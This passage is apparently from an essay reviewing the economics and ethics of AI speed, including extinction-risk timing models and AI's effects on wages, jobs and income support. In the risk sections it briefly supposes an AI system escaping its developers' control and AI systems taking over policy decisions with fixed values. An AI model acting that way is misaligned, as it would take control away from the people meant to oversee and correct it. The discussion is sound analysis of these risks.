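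Bostrom's conclusion also depends on treating a happy life that never begins as a loss. Many people instead hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view, that morality concerns only those who exist or who will exist whatever anyone does. On such a view, Bostrom wrote, extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease, but it wouldn't outweigh everything else. A person-affecting view also favours speed to some extent, because people alive today can benefit from a new technology only if it arrives before they die.

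### A year ahead of schedule

The more ordinary case for speed rests on rising living standards and does not depend on colonising space. The philosopher Toby Ord found a gap in it. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he draws humanity's quality of life as a curve that rises over time, with the area under it representing the total value of the future. If people made every kind of progress, from medicine to morals, a year earlier, the whole curve would shift a year to the left. Because the curve rises, almost every year would then be better than it would otherwise have been.

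But the curve has to end somewhere, and the value of the shift depends on what ends it. Suppose a year is worth 100 now and will be worth 300 at the end. If an asteroid or the dying Sun ends the curve, the date stays the same, so people would skip a year worth 100 and gain an extra one worth 300. If people are bound to destroy themselves soon after they invent some weapon, the end will also come a year sooner, so they would skip the year worth 100 and gain nothing.

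- Fixed end date: 300 − 100 = a gain of 200
- End comes a year earlier: 0 − 100 = a loss of 100

Ord compares the loss to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

Someone unsure which ending to expect can combine the two results. If p is the probability that the end moves with progress, the expected gain from speed is 300 × (1 − p) − 100, which is positive when p is below two thirds. If the last year before a fixed end would be worth 10,000, speed would be better when p was below 99 per cent. People who expect a very valuable far future can therefore accept Ord's argument and still favour speed, as long as speed doesn't itself raise p.

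Ord argues that the usual evidence for progress, the long record of better health and higher incomes, doesn't show whether progress also brings humanity's end closer. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad. Progress might postpone the end by protecting people from natural threats, but in 2019 Ord and two colleagues estimated the risk of extinction from such threats at below one in 870,000 a year. Someone who cares less about the future than the present could still prefer to have the good years early. Ord finds that a troubling defence of progress because it would take from people at the end to benefit people now.

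Even if the end does move, the loss is only one year at today's standard of living, which is too little to make fast progress reckless. But people who fear AI think haste could cause something worse, a catastrophe that would otherwise never happen.

### Less time in danger

The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner think haste could make catastrophe less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of existential catastrophe per year at a given moment. The probability of surviving is

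S = exp(−area under the curve of δ over time)

If the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year for 50 years, the area under the hazard curve is 0.05 and the chance of survival is about 95 per cent. If people get through the same stage in 25 years, the chance of survival is about 97.5 per cent. If they stay at that stage forever, the area keeps growing, and their chance of survival is 37 per cent over 1,000 years and less than 1 per cent over 5,000.

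If danger depends only on which technologies people have, acceleration can't reduce their chance of surviving indefinitely. Either the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero and they gain by reaching safety sooner, or it doesn't and catastrophe comes at any speed. Acceleration would still bring that catastrophe earlier, which is the loss Ord counts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again.

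They expect the hazard rate to fall because richer people buy more safety. In their model, technology A sets how much people could consume. People consume a share x of this and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β

where δ₀ is a constant, α measures how much danger new technology adds, and β how much danger people avoid by consuming less. If α were as large as β, people could stay safe only by giving up nearly all their consumption. Otherwise the hazard rate rises while people are poor and give up nothing, then falls as they come to have more to lose and less need of extra income. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found one in pollution.

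The result depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income brings the same gain. If γ is 2, each doubling brings half the gain of the one before. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving for good only if γ is above 1. Otherwise people's willingness to pay for safety grows too slowly, and the remaining risks add up until catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with other economic research. But Stevenson and Wolfers found that each doubling of income brings the same gain in life satisfaction, which, taken at face value, would put γ at 1 and rule out long-term survival in the model.

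With γ at 1.5 and a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent today, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap that put technology ten years ahead would add about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of danger. This modest gain assumes that the leap itself is safe.

Faster progress might not raise total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, the danger of having a technology, from transition risk, the danger of introducing one. A stock of nuclear weapons is dangerous for as long as it exists, while an AI system that might escape its developers' control is most dangerous when they build and release it. Releasing such systems twice as fast halves the time spent at each stage. If it also doubles the hazard rate (the risk per unit of time), total risk stays the same, just as playing Russian roulette faster doesn't change the odds per shot.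 If developers have so little time to learn from each release that the hazard rate quadruples, total risk doubles.

When existing technology and new development both carry risk, some middle speed may be safest. Suppose a stage of development takes 50 years at normal speed. Existing technology adds 0.1 per cent a year to the hazard rate. New development adds 0.4 per cent at normal speed, four times as much at double speed and a quarter as much at half speed. The chance of catastrophe during the stage is then about 22 per cent at normal speed, 35 per cent at double speed and 18 per cent at half speed. If new development added only 0.025 per cent at normal speed, double speed would be the safest of the three.

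In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The business writer Web Smith goes further, telling executives in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But he also quotes the paper's warning that faster growth raises transition risk if danger rises faster than the pace of experiments.

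The model can also fail if only part of society speeds up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology keeps adding danger while safety measures improve at their own pace. Humanity has some chance of surviving if technology grows slowly enough, and none if it grows much faster. Something similar could happen if AI sped up while laws and treaties didn't.

Finally, the model assumes that policymakers choose the best balance between safety and consumption, which they may not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that AI systems might take over such decisions, with values that became fixed before anyone realised that growth was increasing the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn readers not to use their argument against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". They name Andreessen as someone who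 might be read as never wanting to give up much for safety, and say that their paper does not support that view.

### Will the danger pass?

Bostrom's ten million years and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's chance of surviving for good both depend on the danger being temporary. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it is. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) supposes that every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries on average, or four centuries if r is 20 per cent. Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent would add about five years' worth of civilisation, rather than ten million, because the survivors would still face a 20 per cent risk in the next century.

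People who think the risk is very high therefore have less reason to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, unless they also think it will soon drop. Suppose the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, would add 16 centuries of expected survival. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut would add less than half a century.

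Thorstad thinks the reasons to expect such a drop are weak. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad sees no trend strong enough to make the world hundreds of times safer. He also criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the growth model for making consumption the source of danger, although the worst risks are supposed to come from technology. That criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 version, which ties the hazard rate to technology, but his other objections do. Safety research can be dangerous, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. A country that pays to protect the whole world gets only part of the benefit, so each country will tend to spend too little.

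Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by managing other risks, which is a large gap if his argument is applied to AI. But he does weaken the claim that a tiny gain in safety justifies almost any delay. His argument doesn't justify recklessness, because extinction would still kill more than eight billion people. Even ignoring the distant future, one percentage point of extinction risk means more than 80 million deaths on average.

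### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs this danger against higher incomes. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore seems worthwhile, because it raises consumption by 10 per cent while the expected loss of life is worth 6 per cent of consumption. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, they should turn the AI off.

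How soon that happens depends on γ. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 per cent from the start, so they should never turn the AI on.

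Jones then considers a single gamble. People can adopt the AI now, at some risk of immediate extinction, or carry on with 2 per cent growth for ever. These are the highest risks of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
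| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, income can do only a limited amount of good, so even infinite income justifies only a small risk. When γ is 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10 per cent for fast growth alone. Longer lives matter so much because in this model an extra year is worth as much to someone who expects to live 200 years as to someone who expects 100, whereas an extra dollar is worth much less to the rich.

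At a γ of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite income from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if death rates halve. The 91 per cent figure comes from assuming that death rates would never fall without this AI. If doctors would have halved them by 2150 anyway, the AI would only bring the benefit forward, and someone who cares about the distant future would have little reason to take the risk.

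Jones mostly compares using AI now with never using it, and he acknowledges that waiting until it is safer may be better than either. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for safety research during a pause, and corrected calculations in 2025 showed that pausing was best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would disagree, since survivors can rebuild. His model also implies that poorer people should accept bigger gambles, because they have more to gain from extra income. People in rich countries therefore shouldn't assume that everyone shares their caution, but poor people have no more say than anyone else over the risks that AI companies take.

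### The case for people now alive

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom returned to the question of speed, this time considering only people now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when it would be best for them to launch an AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease considering risky surgery, because everyone alive will die without new treatments.

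Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence had only a 10 per cent chance of producing such long lives and otherwise left life expectancy at 40 years, the threshold would still be 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it would be 25 per cent. Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year a little less than the one before, but with the curve he uses, this would lower the threshold only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

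These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, but most safety-focused critics would rather launch later. Their case depends on whether researchers can reduce the risk fast enough to outweigh the deaths that occur during the delay. In Bostrom's standard model, one person in 40 dies each year. If the risk is 20 per cent and a year's work would lower it to 18, the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent. That is a relative increase of one fortieth, which roughly offsets the year's deaths. If the work would lower the risk to 10 per cent, waiting is clearly better.

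But an annual death rate of one in 40 is more than three times the real rate. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. To keep his model simple, Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, but most people now alive will die decades from now, so the model overstates the harm of a short delay. At the real death rate, a year's wait would break even if it lowered the risk from 20 to 19.4 per cent.

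Even with the higher death rate, Bostrom often finds some waiting worthwhile. Delay helps least when safety research is going very slowly, because waiting barely reduces the risk, or very quickly, because the risk soon falls enough to launch. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers test the actual system. Accelerationists would welcome the fast development but not the pause, which would require someone to hold back a finished system while competitors pressed ahead.

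He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move into military programmes or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. But if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, it could make sense to wait much longer for a safe one.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old and the sick have less time to wait than the young and healthy, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one. An elderly investor or president might therefore want to launch sooner than would be good for a child.

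In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to cite its calculation in favour of speed even though it assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. In the version of the paper he posted online, he also stressed that he had left out how timing affects humanity's long-term survival. People who quote the 97 per cent as a risk worth taking leave out these conditions.

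### How likely is catastrophe?

Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe from AI, so researchers ask experts and forecasters to estimate it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was a 5 or 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The two groups debated for months but hardly changed each other's minds.

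Some estimates for all dangers together are higher. Thorstad cites Ord's figure of one in six for existential catastrophe by 2100, and a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, though its attendees were presumably more worried than most people. Both AI surveys also predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the risk today.

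The superforecasters' figure is below every limit in Jones's table. The AI researchers' 5 per cent is almost exactly the limit for fast growth when γ is 2, but far below the limits that assume AI also extends lives. Two people who accept the same estimate could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead if only one of them expects AI to extend lives.

Even if a risk is worth taking, it may be worth pausing to reduce it first. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause. If the pause cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, it would save about 415 million of the people now alive, on average. Pausing would then save more lives than going ahead, unless AI would have prevented at least two thirds of the deaths in those ten years. If the pause cut the risk only to 9 per cent, going ahead would save more lives as long as AI prevented more than about an eighth of those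 deaths. If the risk was only 0.38 per cent to begin with, removing it would save about 32 million people, or one for every 20 who died during the pause.

These sums assume that governments would keep to the pause, which Verdon doubts. They also leave out everyone not yet born. Counting them strengthens the case for a pause that works, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a ten-year delay would prevent few of them. Bostrom's two papers tend towards opposing conclusions largely because the 2003 paper counts everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 paper counts only people alive now.

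## What happens to human work when AI can do it

AI that works as its developers intend could still disrupt most people's lives, because it may do the work they do for a living. People who want AI to advance quickly disagree about what would happen next. Some expect human work to survive and pay better than ever, while others expect wages to collapse but think most people will be better off anyway.

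### Tasks, machines and wages

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. The people it displaces then compete for the tasks that remain. Automation also makes production cheaper, so customers may buy more and firms may need more people for the tasks machines can't do. Over time people may also find new tasks.

Cash machines both displaced American bank tellers and created extra demand for them. The economist James Bessen found that the average city branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40 per cent more of them and the total number of tellers hardly changed. That number has since fallen as customers have moved online. New tasks have mattered even more. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist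 in 1940.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow this process all the way to the last human task. The tasks in their model complement one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, where twice as many cooks are little use without more waiters. With the values they choose for their simulations, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If Φ gets too high for the stock of machines, people end up working on the same tasks as the machines. Output is then A × (K + L), and an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine.

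Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks and a labour share (the fraction of national income paid for work, the rest going to owners of capital) of 66 per cent. Their formula gives these results, with output and wages both starting at 100:

| Tasks machines can do | Stock of machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Unchanged | 100 | 100 | 66% |
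| 70% | Unchanged | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 70% | Doubled | 163 | 156 | 63% |
| All | Unchanged | 131 | 36 | 18% |
| All | Doubled | 239 | 36 | 10% |

Automating more tasks without building more machines raises output but lowers wages, because workers crowd into fewer tasks. If the stock of machines also doubles, wages rise by more than half, because the machines still need people to do the remaining 30 per cent of tasks. Once machines can do every task, the wage drops to 36, however many machines there are.

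As long as some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year in the long run. Faster automation means faster wage growth until that share is shrinking by 9 per cent a year. Beyond that, investment can't keep up and wages grow more slowly, and above 18 per cent they collapse. The thresholds depend on how quickly an economy can build machines, but accelerationists are right that workers can gain from faster automation over a wide range.

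### Two dollars an hour

Suppose AI can do every task, and the computing that replaces an hour of human work costs $2. No employer would need to pay more than $2 for that hour, however skilled the worker is and however much customers value the result. An architect who earns $60 an hour would have to accept $2 or find a client who insisted on a human. If the computing cost $100 instead, she could keep her old wage. Even at $2, a garment worker in Bangladesh might keep her job for a while, because she earns well under a dollar an hour.

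Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all useful work and computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy or logistics, and supplementary if it can, as perhaps with crafts or hospitality. Owners of computing power eventually automate every bottleneck. They may leave some supplementary work to people, but only where people do it for less than the computing would cost. Either way, a worker earns at most the value of the computing that could replace her in the hardest task she can do.

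Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps rising with computing power, and the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, and that they might one day reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains together perform less than 10²⁸, which would be a negligible fraction of that total.

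A collapse in labour's share of income doesn't by itself make workers poorer. Suppose total income is $100 and workers earn $60 of it. If AI raised total income to $6,600 and wages to $66, workers would be 10 per cent better off even though their share had fallen from 60 per cent to 1 per cent.

Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wage. An AI economy that paid workers as a whole less than that would be using them inefficiently, which competition rules out. But the proof covers only total wages, so individual workers can still lose badly. It also fails if people in the zone have to compete with AI companies for land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

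The proof also compares an economy with AGI to one with no computing. Korinek and Suh's formula gives a wage of 36 both when machines can do every task and when they can do none. In their model, AI therefore can't leave workers worse off than they would be without machines. But today's workers earn nearly three times that wage, because machines still can't produce without them. Both models are consistent with a very large pay cut.

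Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What machines take over | Growth in output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | About 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
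| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Not stated | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The outlook for wages worsens if a fixed resource such as minerals limits growth. It improves if AI also speeds up invention, or if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs." They also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing share of output.

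The change could come smoothly or in jumps. Restrepo expects a gradual transition if computing power is scarce, because companies will automate each task only when they can spare the computing. If know-how is scarce instead, people with the last skill that AI lacks may earn very high pay until a new algorithm suddenly cuts it.

### Why machines might not end well-paid work

Optimists point out that people have predicted mass unemployment many times. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930. In 1964 a group of academics and activists told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, yet more than twice as many Americans have jobs today. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith adds that the typical American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

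This record is a good reason to distrust predictions of disaster from a machine that does some jobs. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that can do them all, because displaced workers have always moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that AGI could do the new tasks as well. Richer customers will probably always want more things, but their spending creates jobs for people only if people, rather than machines, supply what they buy.

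Smith's main argument is about comparative advantage, and it applies even if AI is better than people at everything. He supposes that a certain amount of computing, which he calls a gigaflop, can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Moving the AI from engineering to medicine would gain $800 of better treatment but lose $2,000 of engineering, so the human should see the patient even though the AI is five times as good at it.

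She keeps her job, but her pay depends on how scarce computing is. Since the AI is five times as good, a fifth of a gigaflop can replace an hour of her work. That costs $400 when a gigaflop is worth $2,000 elsewhere, so nobody would replace her. If companies build so much computing that one more gigaflop is worth only $10 anywhere, replacing her costs $2. Smith replies that a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for AI, so the value of computing will never drop to zero. It doesn't drop to zero in Restrepo's model either, but her pay can still fall to $2 an hour.

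Smith acknowledges that the argument can fail, as it did for horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made it more profitable to use city land and people's time for something other than keeping them, and their number plummeted. People could lose out in the same way, because they and AI both need energy and land. When Smith republished his essay two years later, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid work was possible, and he favoured some limit on how much land and energy data centres can use. His argument works best if governments restrain the growth of AI, so it is an odd one for accelerationists to rely on.

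Barnett shows the danger with a standard formula for the wage:

w = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

L is the amount of labour, including AI that can replace people, K is capital and A is technology. If a is 0.6 and AI increases labour tenfold while nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold and b is 0.3, wages still fall by about 21 per cent, because the amount of land hasn't changed. Technology would have to improve by about 26 per cent to make up for that. Barnett thinks it may well do so for many years, but that invention must eventually slow as it approaches physical limits. He estimated a one in three chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

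Customers may prefer human workers, as many already do for live music or funerals. If enough of them do, wages in Korinek and Suh's model can keep rising even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference would be very strong, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. They probably wouldn't, but they might still want a human to coach the child's football team. Advances in AI weaken this argument for well-paid human work less than any other, though nobody knows how many jobs this preference could support.

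### The case for automating everything

The startup Mechanize wants to automate all work. Barnett founded it in 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had worked with him at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Fortune reported that one campaigner, who wants to pause AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Unlike Smith, the founders don't expect well-paid jobs to survive.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can prevent full automation. Inventors often make the same discovery independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with the process that still supplies the world's aluminium, which suggests to Barnett and his colleagues that technologies appear soon after they become possible. They note that governments have restricted nuclear power, which has good substitutes, but failed to stop the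 spread of nuclear weapons, which lack them. They expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that only helps them, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there. They also expect that a country that refused such AI would fall far behind.

Barnett and colleagues make a good case that a useful invention will rarely depend on one inventor. But they concede that governments can delay a technology, and a delay may matter a great deal to workers, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model depend on the pace of automation. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago, the founder of another AI startup, argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. If he is wrong and full automation is coming anyway, Mechanize can only speed it up, so its founders need to show that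 faster automation is better.

A writer who largely shares the determinism of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that they give this second claim barely a paragraph and a half. They made a fuller case for it two weeks later in *Life after work* (2025), which accepts that wages may fall below subsistence but points out that people can also live on investments, rent and pensions. Children once had to work because their families were poor. When machines made families richer, parents sent them to school instead, and hardly anyone thinks that children lost out. Adults could also stop having to work.

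Their other example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and the few citizens receive generous benefits, including pensions of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, robots would do the work that migrants do in Qatar, and all of humanity would be in the citizens' position. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

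The sum roughly works, since ten times today's federal revenue is about $50 trillion, and $150,000 for each of some 270 million adults comes to about $40 trillion. But more than four fifths of federal revenue now comes from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, so revenue would grow with output only if the government taxed the owners of machines instead. Both historical examples also depend on someone willing to share. Children lived on their parents' earnings, and Qatar's government shares its gas wealth with its citizens but not with the Nepalese builders who work in Doha.

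Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing might "perhaps even starve", though they consider the risk small in rich democracies, which have spent a growing share of their income on welfare for a century. That record is much less reassuring elsewhere, because the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth and most of them live in countries that could tax few AI companies. Barnett and colleagues have shown that full automation could make nearly everyone richer, but their case that it will is much stronger for Americans than for Bangladeshis.

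Mechanize also expects the change to take time. Its *How to fully automate software engineering* compares AI that writes code to compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Compilers produce nearly all such instructions today, and software engineers still have jobs.

### What employment data show so far

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a 2025 study with records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, total employment at the firms in the data had grown by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed occupations had grown by 4 per cent.

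Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap on the same measure was 15 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and young workers' base pay barely changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, as the task model predicts.

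Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, and part of their later decline reversed that boom. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees cuts the estimated difference between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. A large government survey shows a much smaller difference for 2022 to 2024, about 2 points compared with 13 in the ADP data, and the survey's difference may be due to chance.

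Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed, and they and others have suggested the 2022 jump in interest rates as an alternative. The Stanford team replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that rates are a poor explanation for a fall that hit beginners hardest. Their August data support this, since allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result. Remote work is harder to dismiss. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used job advertisements and online career profiles to show that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI, although the Stanford team couldn't reproduce this with payroll data.

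Studies of individual firms disagree too:

- **Denmark.** Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its own earlier trend. By late 2025 these firms had fallen 11 per cent further behind trend than firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired less but didn't cut wages. The effect was too small to show up in national employment.
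- **France.** Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as others did.
- **United States.** Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, reports that heavy users of AI among more than 21,000 firms increased their workforce by 10 per cent over two years, and their entry-level staff by 12 per cent. Kharazian works for Ramp, the payments company that supplied the data, and firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than the rest.

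These results needn't contradict one another. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) separate two effects of AI on a firm that adopts it. The firm becomes more productive, which can lead it to hire more workers of every kind, and AI changes how much of each kind of work the firm needs. The first effect may matter more at a growing technology company, and the second at a small Danish accountancy practice. A firm that grows may also take customers from rivals that then shrink, so job growth at firms that use AI doesn't show what happens to total employment.

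Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Young people who can't get a job in software may be working in jobs less exposed to AI, which would reconcile this finding with the payroll data.

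AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it hasn't caused mass unemployment. Steady overall wages don't show which future to expect, because wages also rise a little before they collapse in Korinek and Suh's 20-year path to full automation.

### Replacing the wage

If wages did collapse, governments would have to replace a great deal of income quickly. In Korinek and Suh's model, going straight to full automation with today's machines would raise output from 100 to 131 and cut total wages from 66 to about 24. Replacing the lost 42 would take nearly a third of the new output. American governments at all levels now collect only about a quarter of national income in tax, and they already spend it. The first years would be the hardest to pay for, because if the economy then grew by 18 per cent a year, the same payment would take about 4 per cent of output after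 a little over a decade.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the four scenarios for policymakers and concludes that policy has to be adaptable because the outcomes differ so much. Payments that start automatically when labour's share of income drops would fit that advice, since nobody would need to predict when the drop will come.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns. Norway already does something similar with oil. Its sovereign wealth fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and the government normally limits itself to spending 3 per cent of it a year, or roughly $11,000 a head. The fund invests abroad, so a country with a similar fund could benefit from AI companies without having any of its own. But it would need money to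 invest, and it would have to buy shares before other investors realise what they will be worth.

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that this hasn't reduced employment overall. Larger payments may reduce it slightly. The non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Working less is usually a drawback of a basic income, but it hardly matters if machines do the work. More worryingly, the recipients felt less stressed only in the first year, and by the second they felt no better than the comparison group.

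### Replacing the work

People who lose their jobs usually lose more than money. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had much more free time, yet they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later argued that a job provides a timetable, company, a shared purpose and a place in society, as well as income. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed thousands of Germans through the 1980s and found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain.

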